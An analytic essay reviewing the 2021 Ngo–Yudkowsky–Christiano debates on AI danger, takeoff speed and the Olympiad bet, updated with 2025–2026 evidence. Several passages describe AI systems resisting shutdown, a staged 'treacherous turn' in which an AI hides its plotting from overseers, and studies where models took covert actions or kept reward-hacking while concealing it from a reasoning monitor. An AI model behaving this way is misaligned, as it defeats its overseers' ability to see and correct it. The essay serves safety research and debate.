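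Ngo answered that all of these come in degrees. Some physics is barely distinguishable from mathematics, and reading a file of particle collider results is very different from seeing and hearing while moving around a room. A system that reads such files might do good science with hardly any awareness of itself and only a shallow grasp of how to affect the world. He pictured an agent that had learned to run experiments lasting a few hours or days. It would be very good at finding patterns in the results, but after a week or a month it would forget what it was doing, because nobody had trained it to keep going for that long.

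Yudkowsky thought the underlying ability mattered, not the amount. He said that making one mRNA vaccine in the sixteenth century would not have been much easier than making a hundred million. He also conceded that an AI that only studied observations it had no part in producing would be less dangerous than one that ran experiments, and said he would himself limit how far back a system can look, as one of several precautions. But he didn't trust such limits to hold. As he remembered it, researchers had trained a language model called Transformer-XL on stretches of about 380 tokens, or pieces of text, and found that it could handle about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by the tenfold increase.

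Whenever Ngo described a safer system, Yudkowsky asked what anyone would do with it. He said that if a rock could save the world, he could build a very safe rock. Ngo had no good answer and admitted that his intuitions about pivotal acts were "not very specific". He warned that if they pursued the subject, he would mostly be saying that nobody could rule things out.

On 8 September Ngo suggested that an AI might monitor every AGI project so closely that the United States and China could work on a joint one without each suspecting the other of racing ahead in secret. Or it might produce arguments or demonstrations alarming enough to make world leaders slow everything down. Yudkowsky thought no real government would agree to enough monitoring, and asked why people weren't already doing it if the AI had so little to contribute. He said the second proposal required superhuman manipulation, which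 is about the worst ability to try to make safe. Ngo dropped the subject, explaining that he was better placed to discuss minds than geopolitics, and more cautious about discussing the latter in public.

Ngo's vagueness hurt his case. Yudkowsky could dismiss every example as either too weak to matter or too powerful to be safe, and Ngo never described one that was neither. The vagueness also made it harder for Yudkowsky to represent him. When Ngo asked for a summary of his position, Yudkowsky said he wasn't sure he could give one "in a non-straw way", because he couldn't see why theorem-provers should tell anyone much about alignment research. Yudkowsky has invented many skeptics in his writing, but after arguing with a real one for two hours, he doubted he could present his view fairly, partly because Ngo himself hadn't explained that connection.

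### Why a plan might be dangerous whoever carries it out

The session on 8 September was mostly about consequentialism. A consequentialist system looks for the action whose result gets the highest score. It doesn't need to be conscious or to think about consequences in words. Yudkowsky's most extreme example was a broken time machine whose outputs always lead to more paperclips. It has no mind, but it is still dangerous to people who get in its way.

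In a later chat with Scott Alexander, Yudkowsky gave a more practical test for consequentialism. He said that a blender may be very good at blending apples without having that as a goal. But if it spat out oranges, pushed itself off the counter, broke into the place where its owner kept the apples and blended them, and did this in several different houses, he would say there was some consequentialism in it, because it kept reaching the same end from different starting points. By this standard, GPT-2, an early language model, was far less consequentialist than a person. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is more consequentialist because it searches through possible moves, but only about Go. It would be much more worrying if AlphaGo began to play badly, without being trained to, so that people would stay for another game.

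Ngo wanted to know whether a system could produce such plans without acting on them. He imagined an AI that receives a goal and a description of a hypothetical situation, then writes a plan for someone else to follow. The plan would be consequentialist, but the AI wouldn't be trying to achieve anything. Yudkowsky said this was a coherent thing to want and might be noticeably less dangerous. But he worried that training on hypothetical situations might not produce a system that cares only about them, and that anyone could turn it into the dangerous kind with a line of code that gave it the real world as its hypothetical.

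Ngo then asked whether training could make an AI spend 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that 1% would be lethal in a system designing nanomachines, and that the share would have to be so small that the system never finished a thought about manipulating them.

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had recently become very good at predicting how proteins fold, and no one thought it was about to take over the world. Ngo asked what made designing nanomachines so different. Yudkowsky called this a potential crux for him, meaning that the answer might have changed his mind. If the two tasks needed the same kind of thinking, people might be able to design nanomachines with a safe successor to AlphaFold. He did not believe it, but he ranked a nanotechnology system that never learned enough to notice human beings among the more plausible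 "miracles" that anyone could name in advance.

Nate Soares, the moderator, thought some of Yudkowsky's points hadn't got across, so on 12 September he wrote them up in his own way. He argued that a plan for founding a company can make the owner rich almost every time only if it includes instructions for spotting and dealing with competitors, whatever its source. If GPT-3 wrote a detailed plan for saving the world, by contrast, the steps would interfere with each other.

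Soares compared a plan that works to a laser aimed at a small, distant target. Such a plan needs a way to refocus the beam in fog and redirect it if there are mirrors. In this analogy, shutting an AI down scatters the beam and changing its goals puts up a mirror, yet people want a plan that gets round every obstacle except these two. Yudkowsky liked the analogy and added that a roomful of people at a workshop had spent several days trying to describe a powerful AI that would let people shut it down, and every suggestion had failed.

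The laser is a better argument than the cars because it gives a reason why usefulness and obedience might conflict, and it doesn't assume that two abilities are the same. It leaves open whether people need lasers. Soares saw this, and guessed that Ngo could accept the whole argument and conclude that the world should find a way to save itself without them. Systems such as AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold would then be encouraging. Soares himself expected such AI neither to save the world nor to destroy it, because he thought the real difficulties would begin only when systems could make much deeper plans. His account of where the two men disagreed was clearer than anything either of them had written.

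Ngo also suggested that an AI could have obedience as its goal as easily as making paperclips. Yudkowsky answered that the world is complicated, so a rulebook covering every situation would be impossibly long, while a system with a simple goal can work out the details for itself. Jaan Tallinn, who was reading along, thought people still like others to follow rules and will tolerate some incompetence in return, because rule-followers are easier to trust. This explains why people would want an obedient AI, but it doesn't make one easier to train.

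After the third session, Tallinn and Yudkowsky also discussed what MIRI's index calls treacherous turns, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough not to need to. Tallinn asked for concrete steps. Yudkowsky described an AI that at first plots openly, while its makers train away the visible signs or ignore them. Later it understands people well enough to predict their reactions, and its makers think they have succeeded because they no longer see any plotting. Tallinn could imagine programming a simple model of most of these stages, but not the one in which a system hides its thoughts from people who can read them. Yudkowsky agreed that this stage was much harder to specify.

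### What had anyone predicted with it?

When Ngo and Yudkowsky met again on 14 September, Ngo had a more general complaint. Years earlier, Yudkowsky had argued that AI would become powerful by repeatedly improving its own design, but it had made great progress without doing so. Ngo thought Yudkowsky had trusted one powerful idea too much then and was doing the same with consequentialism now.

Yudkowsky replied that his argument about self-improvement had been right but incomplete, because he had missed the duller possibility that companies could get a long way just by using far more computing power. He granted that another surprise might come before AGI, but said nobody should count on it being helpful. Ngo asked whether the chance of a helpful surprise was above or below 10%. Yudkowsky said it was below, largely because people seemed so unprepared to take advantage of one.

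Ngo then asked what successful predictions anyone had made with expected utility theory, the formal idea behind consequentialism. In this theory an agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, so the worth of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*o* | *a*) × *u*(*o*),

where *p*(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent does *a*, and *u*(*o*) is how much the agent values it. The agent picks the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky offered the Apollo programme as evidence, since evolution had trained creatures to run around the savanna and they had gone to the Moon. He also said that people want some things more than others, think some things more likely than others, and act accordingly.

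Ngo objected that everybody knew this already. Yudkowsky compared the theory to evolutionary psychology, which explains why people enjoy sex even though nobody needed a theory to find out that they do. Ngo agreed that old facts can support a theory, but he said that people very easily see a beautiful theory in facts they already have, and that testing it on new facts is the best protection anybody has found. He found it strange that Yudkowsky could use the theory to say so much about future AI but so little that was new about anything people could check. Yudkowsky pointed out that there were only two major examples of general problem-solving to learn from, natural selection and human beings. Ngo thought this made it worse that nobody had used the theory to predict anything new about either.

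Yudkowsky denied claiming the certainty of physics. He said that if he were lost in a forest without a map, he would still try to work out which way was north. That is sensible, but Ngo answered that people were less lost than Yudkowsky thought, so the weaknesses of the theory that they were lost mattered a good deal.

Ngo and Yudkowsky continued in writing, and the log by Shah and Yudkowsky reproduces part of the exchange. Yudkowsky argued that Ngo was treating probability theory as the same kind of thing as Newton's theory of gravity, which astronomers used to predict the existence of Neptune. In Yudkowsky's view, probability theory is more like calculus. The question to ask about calculus is how anyone knows that planets move in a way it describes, not whether it is impressive enough to describe them.

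Ngo said he first wanted to know whether the idea of consequentialism was clear enough to apply at all. If the investor George Soros told him that something followed from Soros's theory of "reflexivity", Ngo would have no way to check, and he was in the same position with consequentialism. He wanted advance predictions because they help distinguish a precise concept from a suggestive metaphor.

Ngo was right about this. Anyone who learns calculus can check Newton's working, whereas Yudkowsky had said repeatedly that he didn't know how to teach people to apply his concept. That leaves other people with little reason to share his confidence, even if the concept is right. Yudkowsky was also right to complain that Ngo had not demanded detailed predictions from the best-known essay in favour of gradual progress.

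Ngo made more progress when he asked about particular technologies. Yudkowsky believed no one could, without the world ending, get an AI to make two strawberries identical down to their cells, though not their molecules, and put them on a plate. Ngo thought this task was a reasonable bar. When Ngo asked for the most impressive product he expected to see on sale before the world ended, Yudkowsky suggested anime companions that could hold very humanlike conversations. Ngo had expected something more advanced.

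Yudkowsky also said he expected AGI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialised. On 14 November he called this incautious and suggested changing "expect" to something like not being at all surprised. Companies now sell driverless taxi rides to the public in several American cities, so the original forecast was wrong. Almost no outcome could prove the revised version wrong, because it only says what would not surprise him.

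Soares thought the real dispute was about the period when AI does more than memorise shallow patterns but is not yet a dangerous planner. Ngo hoped that people would spend those years learning how to align real systems, while the world grew much richer and governments took notice. He did not expect a sudden leap past this stage. In the written case he prepared that month, he argued that our ancestors gained so much so quickly because culture began to accumulate. AIs learn from human culture from the beginning, so he thought later systems wouldn't get a sudden boost from it.

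Yudkowsky said his model allowed such a period. In his November comment he went a little further, writing that he would be very pleasantly surprised if there were five years in which AI could greatly increase the world's output and people were actually using it to do so.

### Whether obedience carries over

Rohin Shah took up the argument on 6 November. Yudkowsky told him that optimists talk in abstractions so that they can describe the same imaginary AI as very powerful when asked about its power and harmless when asked about its safety. He challenged Shah to say what a safe AI that helps with alignment would do, a question Ngo had struggled with.

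Shah answered that an AI assistant could study a neural network and give its parts names that people understand, rewrite the network as a readable computer program, or look for situations in which another AI would do something people consider bad. Yudkowsky replied that better inspection would only provide stronger evidence that the systems were planning to kill everyone, without giving anyone a way to stop them. Shah pointed out that developers could train an AI on the bad cases once they had found them.

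Shah also said he found the pessimists' stories vague, particularly about how an AI would come to have the wrong goals. Yudkowsky responded with a story in which a company trains a single system on video games, internet text, puzzles and robots. The system eventually works out that people affect how well it does on its tasks, so it starts to include them in its plans, much as it learned to plan around the monsters in Super Mario. Shah could see how this might lead to catastrophe if nobody took the early signs seriously, but he doubted it would happen as quickly as Yudkowsky thought.

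Yudkowsky had said that training an AI to behave well on harmless tasks would not make it safe on very powerful ones, because the two are so different. Shah replied with Yudkowsky's own car example, saying that Yudkowsky would rightly reject the claim that a robot trained only on blue cars must be bad at driving red ones. Yudkowsky agreed that learning often carries over. But he expected an AI's abilities to carry over and its willingness to accept correction not to, and he referred Shah to the laser. Shah saw no great reason to expect that good behaviour would carry over, or that it wouldn't. This disagreement was more exact than any Ngo had reached, because both men now accepted that an AI might generalise from what it had learned and disagreed about which parts would carry over.

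Alexander raised the same question by comparing AIs to children. A child punished for stealing could learn either not to steal or not to get caught, and most children learn at least some of the first lesson. He asked why the same shouldn't be true of an AI. Yudkowsky answered that evolution has prepared children to respond this way. He compared them to animals that grow a thicker coat in cold weather, which happens only because they have genes for it. An animal without those genes wouldn't grow a thicker coat in the cold. He estimated that the genome holds roughly 7.5 megabytes of instructions for wiring the brain, and said that part of this makes morality easy for humans to learn.

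Alexander wondered whether engineers could give an AI the same structure and the same upbringing. After some confusion, he realized that he had conflated evolution with childhood. These are separate kinds of learning, whereas an AI of the current type does all its learning in one process. He said he would have to reconsider his ideas with this in mind. This difference is a good reason not to expect an AI to learn what children learn, but it isn't evidence that the AI will learn only to avoid getting caught.

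### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Ngo had said that a superhuman theorem prover need not be dangerous, and Yudkowsky had agreed that this was plausible. AI mathematics has since gone far beyond what either man had seen. Both would have expected a proof of a great theorem to leave the world intact, so this progress doesn't favor Ngo's side of the debate.

Their views could be tested against each other using a system that learns mathematics very deeply and almost nothing else. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof came fairly close. It practised on a huge number of problems in a formal language, where a computer can check every step, and together with a second program it reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, the company reached gold-medal standard with a version of Gemini, its general-purpose language model, which wrote its proofs in ordinary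 English. Because a model like that has also read an enormous amount about people and can write software, nobody can use it to find out whether learning mathematics alone would have led to an interest in anything else.

Leading models working as agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Ngo's imaginary scientist lost track of its work after a week because it had not been trained on longer tasks, but companies have trained their models for longer work because customers will pay for it. Yudkowsky had warned in the first session that profitable tasks looked much more problematic than theorem-proving, and he was right that developers would not stop at the safe tasks.

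Ngo was right that agency comes in degrees. The evaluation group METR found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the length of tasks AI agents could complete with 50% reliability had doubled about every seven months for six years. In one of his later conversations with Ngo, Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could get human-level performance simply by enlarging GPT-3's design and giving it more data. Today's agents don't settle whether he was right, because developers have changed the training as well as the size.

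The findings on misalignment bear more directly on the dispute. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 for covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. They then trained it to reason about rules against deception before acting, and its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. This suggests that developers can find bad behaviour and largely train it away, as Shah hoped, although the trained model also remarked more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement.

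Yudkowsky had warned Tallinn that if developers train a system against the bad thoughts they can detect, they may be left with the ones they can't. Another experiment had a similar result. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga, Gao and colleagues penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model went on cheating but stopped mentioning it. That doesn't show that the model planned to deceive anyone, since it could have learned what to leave out from the penalty alone.

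Researchers could run both experiments only because there has been some of the in-between period that Ngo hoped for and Yudkowsky considered only possible. Neither experiment settles whether good behaviour would carry over to much more capable systems.

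## Paul Christiano's case for gradual progress and the search for a bet

Ngo hoped for some years in which AI would be very useful but not yet able to overrule people. Paul Christiano expected such a period and had proposed a way to check whether it was happening. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within one year. Astral Codex Ten puts the current doubling time at about 25 years. Output would double in four years if it grew by about 19% every year, or by 5%, 10%, 20% and then 50%, and hardly anyone could miss either pattern.

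The test concerns the order of two events, so people who disagree about when AGI will arrive can still agree on the test. Christiano expected this order mainly because anyone who can build an extremely capable AI could have built a slightly worse one earlier, and that one would also be very valuable. If someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, it would have been profitable six months earlier for someone else to raise half as much to train one that could only transform it.

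On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on the essay, and Christiano joined him in the channel that evening (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Christiano, too, had been answering a partly imaginary opponent. His essay had described fast takeoff as growth leaping from 3% a year to 3,000%, and Yudkowsky complained that he believed no such thing. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone.

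Yudkowsky gave several reasons why powerful AI might not affect economic figures first. Companies can already design a vaccine in a day but need years to get permission to sell it, so an AI that designs one in an hour changes little. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has reason to wait until it can hide everything. A laboratory's prototype may also be far ahead of anything on sale.

Partway through the commentary, Yudkowsky invented a gradualist called Simplicio, who suggests that some other AI might double the world economy first, without being general enough to improve itself. Asked what kind of AI that would be, Simplicio can only answer that most technologies develop this way. Yudkowsky then stopped writing Simplicio's lines, explaining that any further reply would be unrealistic because gradualists never gave him a concrete picture to work from.

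### Christiano's rival model

Later that evening Christiano filled in some of the missing detail. He pictured bad coding assistants, then slightly less bad ones, and so on, until they made programming much faster. At some point AI would double the speed of the whole field of AI research. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three months.

He gave a simple version of this model a week later, in Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. In it, AI's output doubles about once a year while people do the research. When AI takes over the research, the next doubling takes six months, the one after that takes three, and so on. If each keeps taking half as long as the one before, all the remaining doublings fit within 12 months. Physical limits would interrupt this pattern at some point, but even gradual takeoff, as Christiano meant it, could involve enormous changes within a year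 or two.

Christiano argued that AI would overtake human researchers at about the time it could make progress as fast as they did. He saw no reason to expect it to contribute almost nothing until it could double its own abilities in ten seconds. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI research well enough to graph it.

He preferred to compare self-improvement to a nuclear reactor. Each generation of neutrons in a pile of uranium produces the next, and the outcome depends on *k*, the ratio of each generation's size to the previous one's. After *n* generations, each original neutron has become *kⁿ* neutrons on average. If a pile starts with a million neutrons and *k* is 0.999, about 45 are left after 10,000 generations. If *k* is 1.001, there are about 22 billion. The two piles are almost identical in design, and by analogy an AI only slightly worse than the first dangerous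 one might achieve almost nothing.

Scott Alexander questioned this comparison in Astral Codex Ten. Neutrons disappear unless others replace them, but an AI's improvements last, so any AI that can keep improving itself is already past the threshold, however slow it is. He also doubted that an AI must be able to do all of AI research before it can do any. In some laboratories, interns do much of the work and need the professor only for the hardest problems. That is a good reason to expect partial automation, but not a basis for estimating how long it will last.

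Ajeya Cotra, who also took part in the second conversation, described the dispute more exactly than either man had. The question was how long a given AI would need to turn itself into a superintelligence without human help. Everyone agreed that GPT-3 could never do this. Cotra suggested that Yudkowsky expected the answer to drop from never to a fairly short time, while Christiano expected it to drop to a very long time and then keep shrinking. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement. He and Yudkowsky already agreed that an AI able to do it in two years would come before one able to do it in two hours, but they disagreed about whether the gap between the two would clearly be more than two years.

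### Go, the atomic bomb and the chimpanzee

Yudkowsky had written that people who found the essay convincing were the sort AlphaGo had caught unprepared. Christiano disputed the facts, noting that Go programs had improved by about one stone, a unit of playing strength, every year from 1980 to 2015. He estimated that AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, was about five years ahead of that trend. Hardly anyone had spent money on computer Go before DeepMind assigned a large team to it, so he thought a jump was much more likely there than in an industry where many companies were spending heavily.

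Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen stones as the measure in hindsight because they made progress look smooth, and he asked about Elo, the rating system used in chess. Christiano replied that by a stone he had meant a fixed difference in Elo, and that his graph dated from 2014. But he also redid the calculation. AlphaZero was about 3,200 Elo points above the best program of 2012, and programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, so 16 years of progress had taken five years, which put AlphaZero 11 years ahead of the trend. After allowing for extra hardware and inflated ratings, he settled on a lead of about ten years and agreed that this was "just a lot bigger than 5".

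Yudkowsky's evidence had a weakness as well. He remembered that superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. But two public forecasting sites put the chance at about 65% shortly before the match. By then AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, whereas in 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had extrapolated the earlier trend and suggested that beating the world champion might take about a decade. AlphaGo did break the trend, but forecasters had raised their estimates before it played Lee.

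Chess was less useful to Yudkowsky. Christiano had yearly ratings for chess programs and asked Yudkowsky what he expected a graph of them to look like. Yudkowsky guessed it would jump for IBM's Deep Blue and again for DeepMind's programs, but said he had no strong opinion.

Christiano conceded that the atomic bomb was closer to Yudkowsky's picture than almost any other technology, but he pointed out that it took years and tens of billions of dollars, and that the country that built it accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. Yudkowsky replied that someone who chose the right graph could probably make nuclear weapons look like business as usual too.

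The two men also drew opposite lessons from the Wright brothers. Yudkowsky pointed out that their earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. Christiano said their first aeroplane had to become much better before it mattered, and that by then aviation was turning into an industry. Both are right about aeroplanes. For AI, the question is whether the first version that works will be important straight away, as Yudkowsky believed, or will need years of improvement first.

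Yudkowsky's favourite example was human evolution. He said chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but nowhere near 10% of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano had already answered in his essay that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to make technology, so a small change could improve that ability enormously. He argued that companies will try to make AI useful at every stage, which should leave fewer easy improvements. Astral Codex Ten compares the chimpanzee to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Yudkowsky replied that, whatever caused the change, human evolution still shows that a small change to a brain can bring a very wide range of new abilities.

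Cotra asked Yudkowsky how much his view depended on this change being something other than brain size. Yudkowsky said that if size were what mattered, large dinosaurs should have become intelligent first, since a bigger brain would have been relatively less of a burden for them. Christiano replied that bird and primate brains were growing unusually fast long before humans appeared.

After half an hour, Cotra noticed that Yudkowsky had given reasons to believe in a major innovation between dinosaurs and humans but not between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky apologised for misreading her question and said his model didn't require an innovation in that last step in the same way. He still expected many genetic changes to the brain in that period, but he was less certain of them. This matters because the gap between chimpanzees and humans was his best example of a sudden jump.

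Alexander also tried taking the analogy literally. The roughly seven million years between chimpanzees and humans are about the same share of 500 million years of animal evolution as one year is of AI's history since 1955. He called the comparison forced and said Christiano had persuaded him not to give the chimpanzee analogy much weight as evidence.

### Why they could find so little to bet on

In his first message, Christiano said that events from 2015 to 2020 had gone against Yudkowsky's view, and he offered to bet about 2025. A week later he invited Yudkowsky to choose any topic, such as income from coding models, test scores, robotics, wages or the size of an industry. Yudkowsky replied, "I don't think I know numbers."

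Yudkowsky said his confident beliefs were about a later stage, when AI has gone well beyond human ability. He compared the earlier stage to a rocket's turbulent passage through the atmosphere. He expected some trends to break upwards then but could not say which, just as he could not have picked out Go in 2015. If a graph had followed a straight line for two years, he would probably predict that it would continue for a third, as Christiano would.

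Cotra suggested betting on whether several of a group of benchmarks would break above trend. Yudkowsky said he might not accept even that bet, though other people might be surprised by how much unpredictability Christiano's odds allowed for. Cotra also thought that someone who expected AGI unusually soon should disagree with ordinary forecasters about something before it arrived. Part of her evidence was a prediction of probable doom by 2030, which Rob Bensinger later noted was a misunderstanding of something Yudkowsky had said.

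Christiano accepted that the two views might predict nearly the same events until very late. In that case, he said, Yudkowsky could not also claim that recent history had proved him right and surprised people like Christiano. This was fair, because a theory that makes the same forecasts as its rival can't have a better record, and Yudkowsky had treated AlphaGo as evidence for his view. Yudkowsky may still have been right about the end without having a useful opinion about the years before it.

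Christiano and Yudkowsky kept returning to a bet on economic growth, but Yudkowsky could win it only when the world was about to end. Christiano also predicted that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, would lose its tenfold markup and that its shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. Yudkowsky said readers should be impressed if this came true, but he made no prediction of his own. Christiano warned him not to claim afterwards that he had been right. Nvidia became the most valuable company in the world, so Christiano's clear forecast was wrong, but Yudkowsky deserved no credit for that.

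Yudkowsky and Christiano did name some signs that would make each suspect the other was right. Yudkowsky said that spending of more than $50 billion on a single AGI project would be weak evidence for Christiano's view, and that $10 trillion would favour it by perhaps 20 to 1. Christiano would lean towards Yudkowsky's view if the AI business stayed small, if AI seemed very clever but added little economic value, or if a single new method improved results as much as making a model ten times larger.

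### The Olympiad forecast

Yudkowsky and Christiano finally found a bet while exchanging online comments in November 2021. Yudkowsky wrote that he would not be surprised at all if AI solved a series of theorem-proving problems in 2023 and then reached gold standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in 2024. Christiano put the chance of that at about 1%, then 2%, and at less than 4% by the end of 2025. A reader mentioned that the estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was about 8%. Yudkowsky doubled that figure and said his own probability was at least 16%.

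Christiano then went through ten years of old papers. He had remembered that a gold medal usually takes five correct answers out of six, but four had been enough in more years than he had thought. He raised his probability for gold to 8% and kept 4% for solving the hardest problem.

Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (February 2022). The AI had to be built before the contest and reach gold standard within the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. A silver medal would not count. Yudkowsky never gave a number above 16%, so Christiano treated 16% as Yudkowsky's exact forecast.

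The result could not move a reader very far. By Bayes's rule, one multiplies the odds between two views by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened:

new odds = old odds × 0.16 / 0.08 = old odds × 2.

Somebody who had trusted the two men equally should therefore trust Yudkowsky's view twice as much as Christiano's after a gold medal, moving from 50% to 67%. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour. These numbers may be too large, because neither man had studied the question for more than a few hours. One commenter suggested a factor of 1.05 for a gold medal, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to change one's mind much.

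Christiano also wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by 2.3. Yet he thought the contest was weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem-proving and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. That change seems rather large for evidence he considered so indirect.

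Google DeepMind's silver-standard result in 2024 fell short of the terms, and its programs took up to three days on some problems. The July 2025 results fit the terms much better. OpenAI's model had two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, according to the announcement quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025). Three former medallists gave it 35 points out of 42. Willison reported that Google's gold-standard model also kept to the time limit. Only Google had officially entered, and the organisers certified its result, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

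Shortly before the contest, Christiano had published stricter terms on the page of a prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The developers had to finish the system by 15 July and could not adjust it after seeing the problems. The system had to give one final proof for each problem, with no partial credit. Christiano was willing to accept a company's own grading if it seemed defensible, but Google's result was certified, so he didn't need to. He confirmed that AI had met the challenge, which meant Yudkowsky had won, and the market settled on yes.

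Christiano's forecast did better on the hardest problem, since neither system solved the sixth. Epoch AI argued in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the gold medals were partly luck. The five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. Christiano had worried about this in 2022, because an easy set of problems can make the difference between silver and gold.

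AI also reached gold by a different route than either man had described. Christiano had thought that a fairly traditional theorem-prover might manage it in an easy year. Yudkowsky had guessed that the field needed a trick like the search method behind AlphaGo. OpenAI said it had used general-purpose techniques and had not built its model for the Olympiad, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). Alexander Wei, one of the model's developers, recalled in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that he had considered gold in 2025 "really unlikely" when he joined the company. Christiano wrote on the market page that progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He had underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, but this doesn't show that he was wrong about takeoff.

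### Could Yudkowsky have written Christiano's forecast?

Someone inventing a dialogue could easily have a gradualist predict 8%, but would find it much harder to know that a real gradualist would choose that number, or that he would start at 1% and change his mind after reading old exam papers. Yudkowsky said during the exchange that he had trouble working out what Christiano's view implied.

Yudkowsky's attempts to guess Christiano's predictions support this. In a comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, he listed three things he thought were likelier on Christiano's view than on his own: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling in four years before the world ended, and somebody spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano stood by the doubling and offered to bet on it. But he did not expect many programmers ever to earn $10 million a year,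 and he thought a $10 trillion training run would come only after people had faced the danger from misaligned AI. If Yudkowsky had given all three predictions to Simplicio, readers could have mistaken two of them for consequences of gradualism.

Yudkowsky could have avoided this by asking gradualists for their numbers and giving them to Simplicio. The dialogue would then have contained a real forecast, but only because somebody else had supplied it. Christiano also had a stake in being right. He had said which of his beliefs would change if he was wrong, and three years later he acknowledged that he had been wrong.

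### The dispute in late 2026

World output has not doubled within four years or within one year, so Christiano's main test is still unresolved. The smaller signs are mixed.

The Olympiad results give Christiano some support. Google and OpenAI reached gold in the same month and solved the same five problems, so neither was far ahead on this test, as he expected in a field where several companies spend heavily. In 2021 he thought that investment in AI would eventually reach trillions of dollars, which Yudkowsky said sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his own model. Spending on that scale would therefore count against Yudkowsky, though he also allowed that the AI that ends the world might be an odd prototype developed apart from all that investment.

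Coding assistants have also improved through a series of weaker versions, as Christiano predicted. In 2021 he said that Codex, OpenAI's early coding assistant, was still not useful. Today's agents can often do work that would take a skilled programmer a day. METR found that the length of the tasks AI can complete has grown steadily, which also fits his view. This trend doesn't count against Yudkowsky, because he expected that somebody would be able to draw a smooth line through events even if the world ended.

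Much of AI research is programming, so these agents can do part of it before any AI can do all of it, as Christiano and Alexander argued. The two debaters disagreed mainly about whether this stage would last for years or only months, which is still unknown.

Yudkowsky's best evidence is how little AI has affected the wider economy. AI can reach gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, but world growth is still far below 19% a year. Christiano had said that very clever AI with little economic value would make him suspect that Yudkowsky was right. Customers pay for AI agents, so the technology has some value, but it has not yet greatly increased total output.

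Timing could also be a problem for Christiano's test. Suppose AI soon learns to do nearly all human work and world output then doubles during 2030. A complete four-year doubling would have to fit into the years from 2026 to 2029, so growth would need to speed up almost immediately. Christiano could then lose even if each AI system was only slightly better than the last, because the rest of the economy was too slow to use them. Yudkowsky raised a similar case in 2021, in which AI began to advance wildly in 2025 and the world ended less than four years later. Christiano answered that important assumptions behind his prediction would then have failed, and that he would no longer have much confidence in it.

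## Biological anchors: the same opponent invented and real

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), published on 1 December, attacks Cotra's forecast through an argument in which Yudkowsky wrote both his own lines and those of a character called OpenPhil. The character is named after Open Philanthropy, where Cotra and Karnofsky worked. Karnofsky answered three weeks later in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, so readers can compare an invented opponent with a real one arguing about the same report in the same month. The comparison is imperfect because Karnofsky did not write the report and had read OpenPhil's lines before he wrote his own.

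### How Cotra reached 2052

Cotra forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, Scott Alexander's first review of her report.

Her method turns the forecast into a question about money and computing power. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations, the basic sums that a computer performs. Suppose that training a transformative AI with the methods of 2020 would take *R* operations, that better algorithms have divided this number by *A*(*t*) by year *t*, and that the richest project can then afford *C*(*t*) operations. The AI becomes affordable when

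*C*(*t*) ≥ *R* / *A*(*t*).

Cotra estimated *C*(*t*) from trends in chip prices and spending. Nobody knew *R*, so she took six guesses from biology, which are the "anchors" of the title. Some of them depend on the "horizon", roughly how long an AI must work on something before it gets feedback. A longer horizon means each round of training takes more computation.

| Anchor | Basis of the guess | Operations needed with 2020 methods (median) | Time for the requirement to halve |
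|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes while growing up | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network trained on very short tasks | 10³¹ | 3 years |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network trained on longer tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network trained on very long tasks | 10³⁸ | 2 years |
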